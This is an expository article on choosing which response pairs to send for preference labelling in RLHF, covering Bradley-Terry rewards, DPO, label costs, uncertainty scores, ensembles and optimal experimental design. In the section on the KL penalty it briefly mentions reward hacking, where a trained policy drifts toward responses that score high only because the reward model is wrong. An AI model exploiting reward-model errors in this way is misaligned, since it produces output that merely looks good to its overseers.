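# Choosing which responses to compare when preference queries are expensive

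## What is a preference query, and why does the choice of pair matter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about which of its responses are better. It comes after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good sample answers. No program can reliably score advice, tone or a summary the way one can check the answer to an arithmetic problem. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, therefore describe text generation as a decision problem without a reward function. Developers use comparisons instead, because people usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

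In a preference query, an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and says which response is better. The annotator may be a person or an AI model. AI models now do much of this work, but people still do some of it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, excerpted on the policy-comparison site ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of paid data workers.

The problem of choosing which two responses to show an annotator is older than chatbots. Statisticians have modeled paired comparisons since the 1920s, and research on active learning studies how an algorithm can select examples for people to label. Roboticists inferred what people want from a robot by showing them two movements at a time. Much of the theory for choosing pairs one after another comes from work on dueling bandits, which are decision problems where each round reveals only which of two options won.

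### One round of training

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) provides an example. In each round, the policy (the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses) generates sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts. The sixteen responses to a prompt form its candidate pool. A selection rule, which is a formula that scores possible pairs, picks one pair from each pool. An annotator then answers the 64 queries. In these experiments, the annotator was a program that simulates human choices. The answers update the reward model, a second model that scores responses to predict which ones annotators prefer. Training then shifts the policy toward responses with higher scores, and the updated policy generates the next round's responses.

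That last step needs a brake. In the standard objective, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give it in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the policy $\pi$ should maximize, on average over prompts $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$, and $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_0$. Without the penalty, training can push the policy toward responses that score high only because the reward model is wrong about them, a problem called reward hacking.

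### From answers to rewards

An answer to a query is a bare "this one." To turn such answers into scores, most work assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

With equal rewards, the probability is 0.50. A difference of 1 gives $1/(1+0.37)$, or 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives $1/(1+0.05)$, or 0.95. The curve flattens quickly, since the first unit of difference adds 23 percentage points and the next two together add 22. Even at a difference of 3, about one answer in twenty favors the worse response.

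Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the observed answers are most probable. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum $\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that the language model computes from the prompt and response (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B) and $\eta$ holds the weights to be learned. Each answer provides a single bit for learning these thousands of weights. The choice of pair matters mainly because, in this version, the likelihood depends on $\eta$ only through $\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$. If two responses differ only in length, for example, the answer gives information only about how much annotators care about length.

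The formula also means that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt leaves every predicted probability unchanged. For example, if two limericks score 5 and 4, and two answers to a tax question score −2 and −3, the better response in each pair should win 73% of the time. The limericks' higher scores mean nothing, because no annotator compared a limerick with tax advice. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out a related problem: if a pool holds only near-duplicates, some directions of the parameters stay unknown however many comparisons the developer buys.

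Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same formula but leaves out the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right],$$

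since the one remaining term depends only on the prompt and cancels. DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the annotators' answers are as probable as possible. That saves a training stage. It saves no labels, and the developer faces the same decision about which pairs to buy.

### How many pairs there are, and what one costs

A pool of $d$ responses contains $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, so two responses give one pair, eight give 28, and sixteen give 120. With sixteen responses per prompt, the round with 64 prompts has 7,680 possible queries, and annotators answer 64 of them, less than 1%. Han and colleagues describe a common older practice of generating very few responses and labeling either a single pair or every pair, which avoids having to choose among many pairs. They instead propose generating many responses and labeling only the most informative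 pairs, which makes sense if responses are cheap and labels are expensive.

Preference queries are usually expensive. Published figures for ordinary human comparisons run from ten cents to a few dollars. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which documents the data behind a family of reward models, puts a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for ten seconds to five minutes of work. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses $1.30, a rough replication cost derived from the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt.

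A comparison costs more when it requires an expert or when the responses are long. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to compare two pieces of legal work. The researchers valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on where they had recruited them, or about $4 or $32 a comparison. These values are imputed, since some of the lawyers worked pro bono. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose between two long answers about a source document.

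Banerjee and colleagues generated 214,528 short conversations, each ending in two candidate responses, for $15.56 at commercial prices for a small model. One human comparison at $1.30 costs as much as nearly 18,000 of those conversations. An AI judge is cheaper than a person, but judging still cost them about one cent per pair, more than a hundred times the price of generating the pair, partly because they polled the judge 32 times on each.

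Very expensive models are an exception. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) lists a price of $168 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. At that rate, a 500-token response costs about eight cents and a pool of sixteen costs $1.34, roughly the price of a crowdworker's answer. Long chains of reasoning could easily make the pool cost more than the label. Large pools are therefore easiest to justify when the model is cheap to run or the annotator is an expert.

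### What the comparisons are for

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that "not all pairs of responses are equally important." How important a pair is depends on what the developer wants. The developer may want a reward model that is accurate everywhere, perhaps because it will later score responses that nobody has seen. Alternatively, they may want to find the single best response in a pool, or they may care only about the policy that training produces. These aims can conflict, as a small calculation shows.

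Suppose three responses have true rewards of 3, 2 and −2 and are equally probable under the reference policy, with $\beta$ set to 1. The best policy then produces them about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time. If the reward model scores the middle response one unit too low, its accuracy on that response is off by one unit, but it still identifies the best response because the top response still scores highest. For the policy, the error lowers the objective by 0.067 units. If the reward model instead scores the worst response one unit too high, the effects on accuracy and on finding the best response are the same, but the objective falls by only 0.005, about a fourteenth as much, because the policy rarely produces that response. A developer who cares about the policy should therefore spend far more of the label budget (the number of queries that the money will buy) on the middle response than on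 the worst one.

In simulations where the true rewards were known, Han and colleagues found that drawing responses for comparison in proportion to their probability under the reference policy, which favors the responses the model produces most often, did worse than picking pairs uniformly at random. Pairs that they optimized for the final policy did best. In a separate simulation with 200 prompts and sixteen responses each, the optimized pairs left a gap to the best possible policy that was 4 to 44% smaller than with Dope, a method designed around ranking accuracy. The range is wide and the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the result is better evidence that the choice between these two aims matters than it is for any particular size of improvement.

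### When the choice is made

The developer may have to choose every pair before seeing any answer. Han and colleagues study this case because organizing human annotators is costly and a finished list of queries is easier to hand over. The selection rule can then use the prompts, the responses and the starting model, but it cannot change later pairs in light of unexpected answers to earlier ones.

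Choosing pairs in batches lets the answers from one batch guide the choice of the next. *CoAct* (2026) describes a loop in which the current model generates several responses to each prompt in a batch, the $M$ highest-scoring pairs go to the annotator, the answers join the labeled data, and the model updates before the next batch. Commercial annotation already works in a similar way. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, in which a vendor delivers human comparisons in weekly installments over about six weeks. Batches also help keep the data on-policy, meaning that annotators judge responses from the current version of the model, which Lambert considers especially important for RLHF. However, no answer within a batch can inform the other choices in it, so a careless selection rule may fill the batch with very similar comparisons.

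In the fully sequential case, the developer picks a single pair, waits for the answer, updates the estimates and picks again. This is the dueling-bandit setting. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) borrows this framing, treating the prompt as the context and the responses in the pool as the options, and using running estimates of their quality to guide the next choice. Choosing one pair at a time makes the most of every answer, but it suits an AI judge that replies in seconds better than human annotators who work on a weekly schedule.

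### Two reasons for not knowing the answer

Whatever the setting, most selection rules favor queries whose answers are uncertain, and a prediction of 0.5 can arise in two quite different ways.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data. A reward model may predict 0.5 for two answers about Icelandic inheritance law because its training data contain no comparisons on that subject. A few dozen such comparisons might move the prediction to 0.9.

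Label noise is the randomness that remains however much data the developer collects. Two members of the team behind *Human or Synthetic?* independently judged the same 50 pairs of summaries and agreed on 60% of them, where coin flips would agree on about half. More training data would not have made those two people agree. The Bradley-Terry model has noise of this kind built in: at a true reward difference of 1, the worse response wins 27% of the time even if the reward model is perfect. (Some disagreement reflects lasting differences between people rather than chance, which complicates matters.)

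Training many versions of the reward model on the same answers helps distinguish a toss-up between two responses from uncertainty about which one is preferred. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses a hundred versions and selects the pair on which their predicted probabilities vary most. If all hundred predict 0.5, they agree that the pair is a toss-up, so the variance is zero and the query is a poor choice. If half predict 0.95 and half predict 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the variance is 0.20, and an answer would show which half is closer to the truth. A rule based only on the average prediction would rate the two queries as equally useful.

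## How can one predict how much a comparison will teach?

A selection rule has to score a pair before anyone has judged it. The common scores are the variance of predictions across many versions of a reward model, predictive entropy, mutual information and Fisher information. These four can rank the same pairs quite differently.

### Four scores for one pair

Suppose two reward models fit all the answers so far equally well, so each has a 50% chance of being correct. For each of five unlabeled pairs, each model predicts how likely the annotator is to prefer the first response. Entropy and mutual information are in bits.

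| Pair | The two predictions | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.038 |
| D | 0.60 and 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| E | 0.99 and 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.009 |

Predictive entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is. If $\bar p$ is the average of the predictions, it equals

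$$H(\bar p)=-\bar p\log_2\bar p-(1-\bar p)\log_2(1-\bar p),$$

which is 1 bit at $\bar p=0.5$ and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain. Pairs A, B and D all average 0.5 and so all get the full bit, although the two models make the same prediction about A and opposite predictions about B.

Mutual information measures how much the answer is expected to reveal about the reward model's parameters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compute it as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

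$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}H(p_k),$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_M$ are the predictions of $M$ plausible reward models. The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain even if one knew which model was right. For pair A that is the whole bit, which leaves 0. For pair B each model is fairly sure of its prediction, with an entropy of 0.47, which leaves 0.53. For pair C the models' own entropies are 0.08 and 0.97, averaging 0.53, and 0.73 minus 0.53 gives roughly 0.21 once the rounding is undone.

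One can get the same numbers by calculating how far the answer would shift the odds between the models. Either answer to pair B makes one model nine times as likely to be right as the other. The two answers to pair C shift the odds by very different amounts. About 80% of the time, the annotator picks the first response, and the chance that the model that predicted 0.99 is right rises from 50% to only 62%. The other 20% of the time, the annotator picks the second response, and the chance that the model that predicted 0.60 is right rises from 50% to 98%.

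The variance of the predicted choice probability ranks pairs A, B and C in the same order as mutual information does. D has slightly higher variance than E, but E has almost three times as much mutual information. The gap between E's two predictions, 0.80 and 0.99, is large in practice, because one model gives the second response a one-in-five chance of winning and the other gives it one in a hundred. The "disagreement" score that Zhou and Biyik test is a cruder version of the variance score. It uses the variance of the predicted winners and ignores the probabilities behind them. D therefore scores the same as B, and C scores zero because both models favor the first response.

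Fisher information starts from the features of the two responses. In the linear reward model, let $\delta=\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$ be the difference between their feature lists. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give one pair's contribution to the Fisher information matrix as

$$p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

The outer product $\delta\delta^\top$ shows which directions of the weights the comparison bears on, and $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the answer. Suppose two responses differ by 2 on a length feature and do not differ on a feature for factual errors. At $p=0.5$, comparing them contributes $0.25\times 4=1$ to the entry for length and zero everywhere else. At $p=0.95$, the contribution drops to 0.19. Shen and colleagues compare pairs with such a predictable answer to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which one learns little about how good either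 player is. The true $p$ is unknown, so they use the current model's estimate, which may be poor early on.

A matrix is not yet a score, and a comparison along a direction that earlier answers have already pinned down is worth little however large $\delta$ is. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the remaining uncertainty about the weights. Then $s^2=\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta$ is the variance of the predicted reward difference, and $p(1-p)\,s^2$ is a usable score for a single pair. (Summed over many pairs, the same matrices underlie the classical criteria for choosing a whole set in advance.)

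This quantity also links the four scores. When $s$ is small, mutual information is proportional to $p(1-p)\,s^2$, and the variance of the predicted probability is about $[p(1-p)]^2s^2$. Variance therefore applies the penalty for lopsided pairs, $p(1-p)$, twice, which is why it ranks D ahead of E. Entropy depends only on $p$.

None of the four reflects why the developer wants the information. Mutual information, for example, gives equal weight to every bit about the parameters, even if it concerns responses that the policy almost never produces.

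### Why entropy spends labels on noise

*RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the standard decomposition of an answer's entropy into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters. Label noise is the average entropy that remains once the parameters are known. A rule that selects pairs with the highest total entropy can therefore end up selecting the noisiest ones.

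Suppose a pool contains 1,000 pairs of nearly interchangeable summaries, like pair A, and 1,000 pairs like C. With a budget of 1,000 labels, the entropy rule selects only the interchangeable pairs, because each has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0.73 for each pair like C. Those labels don't help distinguish the two models. Further training doesn't correct the mistake, because 0.5 is the right prediction for a toss-up and the prediction stays there.

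In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) seem to have run into this problem with human comparisons of summaries. Using an entropy-style rule, they drew sixteen comparisons at random, requested a label for the one with a prediction closest to 0.5, and repeated this up to 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was not significantly more accurate than one trained on random comparisons. They conjecture that label noise varied a lot between pairs and was often large enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty.

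Their explanation also implies that entropy should work when label noise is about the same for every pair, because entropy and mutual information then differ by a constant and rank the pairs identically. Something similar may explain the more favorable result in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), where combining a single model's entropy with the variance across an ensemble worked better than using either alone. Each label in that work records whether a reasoning step is correct, which depends less on taste than a choice between two summaries does.

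Zhou and Biyik compared the scores directly on twelve simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot walk, with a simulated annotator and 60 queries per task. They tried five ways of representing uncertainty. Mutual information was the only score with which all five did about as well as random selection or better. Disagreement came next and entropy last. But with crowdsourced human labels, none of the five beat random selection. They attributed this to differences between the annotators.

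### Where the plausible models come from

Every score except entropy needs a way to represent which reward models remain plausible, but ordinary training produces only one model. Most methods create several by varying only a small part of the network, because separately training complete reward models with billions of parameters each usually takes too much compute.

The most common shortcut is an ensemble of small heads. The developer runs the language model once on the prompt and response and keeps its embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes them internally. Many small networks, called heads, each turn that embedding into a reward. *RewardUQ* uses twenty heads, each with two layers of 128 units, or roughly half a million weights per head for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Each head starts from different random weights and trains on the same comparisons while the language model stays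 frozen. To score a pair, the developer converts each head's reward difference to a probability and applies the formulas above.

Extra heads add almost nothing to a model's size. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten linear heads on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, with 20,480 trainable weights in all. To two decimal places, the model takes up 9.34 GB with either one head or ten. Although the heads trained alike, the reward differences they predicted varied substantially.

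Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so one head's rewards may settle around 0 and another's around 100 even if the heads agree on every pair. The standard deviation of each response's reward across heads would then indicate a very large uncertainty despite this agreement. *RewardUQ* addresses this by adding a penalty during training that pulls rewards toward zero. Computing the difference within each head before comparing heads also solves the problem, because the offsets cancel.

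Heads may agree even where they have no data, because similar training leads them to similar functions. Random prior functions, which Ian Osband and colleagues developed for exploration in reinforcement learning, address this. Each head's output is the sum of a trainable network and a second network with fixed random weights. Training adjusts the first network until the sum fits the answers to the available comparisons. It doesn't offset the random network where there are no comparisons, so the heads' predictions still differ there. *RewardUQ* does something similar by penalizing heads for moving far from their random starting weights.

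Epistemic neural networks build on the same idea. The network takes an additional random input, called an index, and each value of the index yields a different version of the reward model. A small add-on that reads the main network's embedding can handle the index and the random prior, so each additional version requires one more pass through the add-on. The hundred versions in Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* belong to this line of work. The main weakness is that the developer has to choose the size of the random prior. If it is too small, the versions agree everywhere, and if it is too large, it determines which pairs get labels. Zhou and Biyik leave comparing their method with epistemic neural networks to future work.

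### A Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian treatment of the last layer replaces the list of models with a formula. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, first train a reward model in the usual way. They then measure how sharply the training loss curves around the weights they found, for the final layer only. A sharp curve means that the data rule out nearby values, and a flat one means that many values fit about equally well. The Laplace approximation turns this into a bell-shaped distribution over the weights, centered on the trained values, with covariance $H^{-1}$, where

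$$H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top+\lambda I.$$

The sum is the Fisher information from the comparisons labeled so far. The last term is a prior of strength $\lambda$, which stands in for data in directions that no comparison has measured. With $\Sigma=H^{-1}$, the earlier formula $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta$ gives the variance of a new pair's reward difference without sampling.

Restricting the method to the last layer makes it computationally feasible. Cercola and colleagues' final layer has about 512 weights, so $H$ has some 262,000 entries. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, $H$ would have 17 million entries, which is still easy to store. If it covered every weight in a seven-billion-parameter model, it would have about $5\times10^{19}$.

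The drawback is that the method treats every weight below the last layer as known. In Cercola and colleagues' language-model test, training changed around six million weights, but the distribution covered only the 512 or so in the last layer. The value of $\lambda$ sets how uncertain the model is in unexplored directions, and the data provide little basis for choosing it. Following earlier work, *RewardUQ* also simplifies $H$ by dropping the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$. These factors change whenever the weights do, so without them each new answer only requires adding one term to the sum. But a comparison with a predictable outcome then counts as much as a close one.

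Cercola and colleagues used the variance of the win probability to choose an opponent for the response that currently looked best. With a 70-million-parameter model and 1,400 answers from an AI annotator, the reward model averaged 59.6% accuracy over three runs, compared with 56.1% when they drew pairs uniformly. They did not check whether the variances matched the errors.

### Gradients of the whole model

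DPO has no separate reward model, so it has no head to put a distribution on. *ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the gradient, with respect to the policy's parameters, of the reward implicit in the policy's probabilities under DPO. This gradient lists how much a response's reward would change if one nudged each parameter. In a linear reward model, the gradient with respect to the weights is just $\phi(x,y)$, so gradients naturally generalize features to nonlinear networks.

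The procedure starts with fresh responses from the current policy. For each one, Lin and colleagues compute the gradient with respect to a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that is cheap to train. They multiply it by a random matrix to shrink it to 8,192 numbers and rescale it to length 1. If $g$ is the difference between the two responses' gradients, the score of the pair is

$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1}g},\qquad V=\sum_i g_ig_i^\top,$$

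where the sum covers the pairs chosen so far. (The formal version adds a small multiple of the identity matrix so that $V$ has an inverse.) A pair whose gradient difference resembles earlier ones scores low. The rule adds each chosen pair to $V$ immediately, without waiting for its label, so that the rest of the batch will differ from it. After 50 choices the annotator answers, DPO updates the policy, and the next round begins.

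This method needs the most computation per candidate. Heads need only a forward pass through the language model, whereas gradients also need a backward pass. A LoRA gradient has 1–2% as many entries as the full model has parameters, so a seven-billion-parameter model produces at least 70 million numbers per response before the shrinking step. After that step, $V$ has 67 million entries, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of its width. Lin and colleagues found that using fewer than 8,192 dimensions hurt performance and using more did not help. They argue that the computation is worth it because human labels usually cost far more, which is plausible for expert annotators but much less so for an AI judge at a cent per pair.

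They also prove that, with high probability, the error in the estimated reward difference is at most a multiple of this kind of score plus a small remainder. The proof applies to very wide, fully connected networks and does not cover the random projection or the rescaling. Language models are transformers, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one of the results they rely on has no general proof for that architecture. In the experiments, a reward model supplied the labels.

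The rescaling clearly helped on long-form questions and made only a marginal difference on summaries, but it deserves some suspicion because the paper gives two opposite reasons for it. The paper says in one passage that long responses have smaller gradients, so the raw score would favor short ones, and in another that long responses have larger gradients, so the raw score would favor long ones.

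The score also lacks the factor $p(1-p)$, so it measures how uncertain the reward difference is but not how much an answer would reduce that uncertainty. Suppose the estimated difference is 5, give or take 1. Whether the true difference is 4 or 6, the better response wins at least 98% of the time, so one answer does little to distinguish the two cases. ActiveDPO gives this comparison the same score as one with an estimated difference of 0, give or take 1, where an answer would be much more useful. Lin and colleagues consider it a strength that the score stays meaningful however confident the model's prediction is. That may be true early in training, when confident predictions are often wrong, but it is harder to defend later.

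### Filtering in a small subspace

Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, lets all layers of the reward model vary, but only in a few directions. They train a network on eight labeled comparisons and save its parameters at 200 points during training. A standard matrix decomposition finds the main directions in which the parameters moved, and the method then describes every reward model it considers with 200 coordinates along those directions. It keeps a best guess and a 200-by-200 covariance matrix for those coordinates.

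An extended Kalman filter, which engineers have long used to track moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the best guess and its uncertainty after each answer without revisiting old comparisons. It predicts the annotator's answer, then moves the best guess in proportion to the prediction error and to the remaining uncertainty. To score new pairs, one draws 100 points from the distribution, expands each into a full network and computes the mutual information.

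The method is fast, taking 12 minutes over 60 queries, roughly a fifth of the time of an ensemble of five separately trained networks. A Laplace approximation over the whole network took almost six hours, and a sampling method for the last layer took thirteen. But the reward models in these tests had just two hidden layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of a language model.

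The method cannot detect anything outside the 200 directions, and it is sensitive to its noise settings, one of which is questionable for preference queries. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the variance of an answer is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 for a toss-up. The filter uses a constant 0.07, so it treats the answer to a toss-up as more than three times as informative as it is, and its uncertainty shrinks too quickly. This matters less in the simulations, where only 5–15% of the labels were wrong, than it would with human annotators who often disagree.

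### How far to trust the estimates

A reward model can have well-calibrated probabilities and still have useless uncertainty estimates. Its probabilities are well calibrated if, among all the pairs where it predicts 0.7, the first response wins about 70% of the time. But a selection rule must also distinguish predictions based on plenty of data from guesses, and good calibration doesn't show which are which.

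Gleave and Irving tested an ensemble's average predictions and the disagreement between its members separately. Every member was a full copy of one pretrained language model, with a new random final layer and its own random half of the data. The average predictions were well calibrated. Testing the disagreement required the true probability of each answer, which no human dataset provides, so they trained an "oracle" on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on a subset of the pairs, with answers drawn from the oracle, and checked whether the members disagreed most where their predictions were furthest off. The rank correlation between disagreement and error, which would be 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, was 0.36 at best. It rose modestly with more members and larger models.

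That is weak guidance for choosing which pairs to label, and picking the pairs with the highest variance did no better in their experiments than picking at random. The models were small by current standards, with at most 1.3 billion parameters, but the ensemble members differed more than those of today's head ensembles because training could change every layer.

*RewardUQ* is more recent and at first sight more encouraging. It compares head ensembles, ensembles of LoRA adapters, a Bayesian last layer and dropout, which gets different predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it. On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, predicted probabilities were typically off by less than ten percentage points, and each method's upper and lower bounds on these probabilities were typically off by less than four. No method was best throughout. The starting network mattered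 more than the choice of method, and the two methods that keep it frozen did much better with a model already trained to predict preferences than with a generic one.

The small errors may overstate how good the estimates are, for two reasons. First, *RewardUQ* favored settings with low calibration error on a validation set before running the final test. Second, its error for the bounds counts only cases where the true frequency falls outside them, so a method that gave bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would score perfectly. A separate measure does reward confident correct predictions, and by that measure gains shrank as models grew, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models. *RewardUQ* did not use any of the estimates to choose comparisons.

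Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensembles failed because all the members came from one pretrained model. Sharing a frozen backbone can cause this kind of failure. Suppose a patient asks about a drug, and two answers differ only in the dose, one safe and one ten times too high. If the frozen network gives both answers nearly the same embedding, then $\delta$ is close to zero. Every ordinary head then predicts nearly even odds, however many heads there are. Adding random priors doesn't help, because the random part takes the same embedding as input. The Bayesian last layer's variance and the mutual information are also near zero, so the pair looks like pure label noise.

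Heads can also agree on a wrong prediction. If annotators mostly saw comparisons in which the longer answer was better, all the heads may learn to reward length and score a long mistaken answer above a short correct one. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of models that predict a robot's movements, distinguishes this kind of error from uncertainty about parameters. The spread across an ensemble can show at most which parameter values are plausible within the chosen model, not whether the model itself is inadequate. This limit is most worrying for rare behaviors that every head scores incorrectly.

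Separate backbones should help, though the evidence is limited. When *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* replaced five heads on a shared network with five independently trained networks, the mismatch between actual error and ensemble spread roughly halved. But the independent networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, and when sizes were equal, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Gleave and Irving proposed pretraining several smaller language models to serve as separate backbones. This loses much of the efficiency that made a shared backbone attractive, and each small model may miss distinctions that one large model would have caught.

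## Which set of pairs is best when all must be chosen in advance?

Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, avoids wasting labels on redundant pairs by scoring the whole list together. A developer who has to send 1,000 pairs to a labeling company at once will usually waste labels by scoring every possible pair separately and sending the 1,000 with the highest scores, because each score is calculated without considering the rest of the list. If the reward model has little data on humor, every pair that differs in humor scores high, and hundreds of them may fill the list when a few dozen would be enough.

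### Adding up the information

A design gives each possible pair $e$ a nonnegative share $w_e$ of the label budget, and the shares add up to 1. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) allows any real numbers that meet these conditions, even if they assign a pair a fractional number of labels. Continuous shares are much easier to optimize than whole numbers of labels. To turn the shares into a list of pairs to label, Han and colleagues treat them as probabilities and draw pairs at random.

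Each comparison adds $p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top$ to the Fisher information matrix, so the average information per label is

$$M(w)=\sum_e w_e\,p_e(1-p_e)\,\delta_e\delta_e^\top,$$

and $n$ labels give $nM(w)$. With enough labels, the errors in the reward model's weights are roughly normal with covariance $(nM(w))^{-1}$. More information therefore means smaller errors, but matrices have no single natural order. One design may measure the annotators' taste for humor well and their taste for length badly, and another may do the reverse. Statisticians have several criteria for choosing between them, each named with a letter.

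| Criterion | Formula | What it improves |
|---|---|---|
| D | maximize $\det M$ | the volume of the region of plausible weights |
| A | minimize $\mathrm{tr}\,M^{-1}$ | the average variance of the weights |
| E | maximize $\lambda_{\min}(M)$, the smallest eigenvalue | the variance in the least-known direction |
| G | minimize $\max_\delta \delta^\top M^{-1}\delta$ | the largest variance among the predictions of interest |

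Suppose the reward model has two features, length and humor, and the labels so far give the information matrix $\mathrm{diag}(2.6,\ 0.1)$. The developer can collect one more label. In one candidate pair, the responses differ by 1 in length and the current model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, so the label would add 0.25 to the first diagonal entry. In the other, the responses differ by 1 in humor and the model gives one of them a 90% chance of being preferred, so the label would add 0.09 to the second.

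An entropy rule would choose the length pair because its answer is less predictable. The determinant criterion would choose the humor pair, which raises the determinant from 0.26 to 0.494, while the length pair raises it only to 0.285. The other criteria also favor the humor pair, which cuts the sum of the two variances from 10.4 to 5.6 and nearly doubles the smallest eigenvalue. The length pair barely changes the sum and leaves the smallest eigenvalue unchanged.

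The best pair can depend on the criterion. Suppose the information is 4 on length and 1 on humor. A pair that adds 4 on length doubles the determinant, while a pair that adds 0.8 on humor multiplies it by 1.8, so the length pair is better under D-optimality. The humor pair is better under A-optimality because it lowers the sum of the variances from 1.25 to 0.81, while the length pair lowers it only to 1.13.

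D-optimality depends only on proportional gains, so the D-optimal design is the same whether the developer measures length in words or in characters. Changing the unit multiplies every design's determinant by the same factor. It could, however, change which design is A-optimal or E-optimal, which is awkward for language models because their features have no natural units. Shen and colleagues give more practical reasons for using D-optimality: A-optimality requires inverting the matrix, and G-optimality requires specifying which responses the reward model will later have to score.

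### How to tell that a design is the best one

For D-optimality, there is a simple test of whether any other design could do better, which Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960. For each possible pair, including those the design leaves out, one computes

$$d_e=p_e(1-p_e)\,\delta_e^\top M(w)^{-1}\delta_e.$$

Let $k$ be the number of weights that the comparisons must determine. The design is D-optimal exactly when no $d_e$ exceeds $k$, and then every pair with a positive share has $d_e=k$.

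The number $k$ appears because the average of $d_e$ over the design's own pairs is the trace of $M^{-1}M$, which is always $k$. If some pair has a $d_e$ above $k$, moving a little of the budget to it raises the logarithm of the determinant at the rate $d_e-k$. If no pair does, no small change can raise the log-determinant, and neither can a large one, because the log-determinant is a concave function of the shares. An algorithm can therefore keep moving budget to the pair with the largest $d_e$ and stop once that $d_e$ is only slightly above $k$, since the difference is an upper limit on how much the log-determinant can still rise.

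The theorem also implies that D-optimality and G-optimality select the same design when each variance is scaled by $p_e(1-p_e)$. G-optimality limits the variance of the predicted reward difference, and $d_e$ is that variance multiplied by $p_e(1-p_e)$. The average of $d_e$ is always $k$, so the largest $d_e$ cannot be below $k$, and D-optimal designs are the ones that reach this minimum.

### Why the best design depends on the unknown rewards

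The test uses the probabilities $p_e$, which the developer doesn't know before buying the labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in an answer depends on how close the two rewards are, so a design is only "locally" optimal, meaning optimal for one particular set of true rewards. Ordinary linear regression doesn't have this problem, because the noise is the same wherever one measures.

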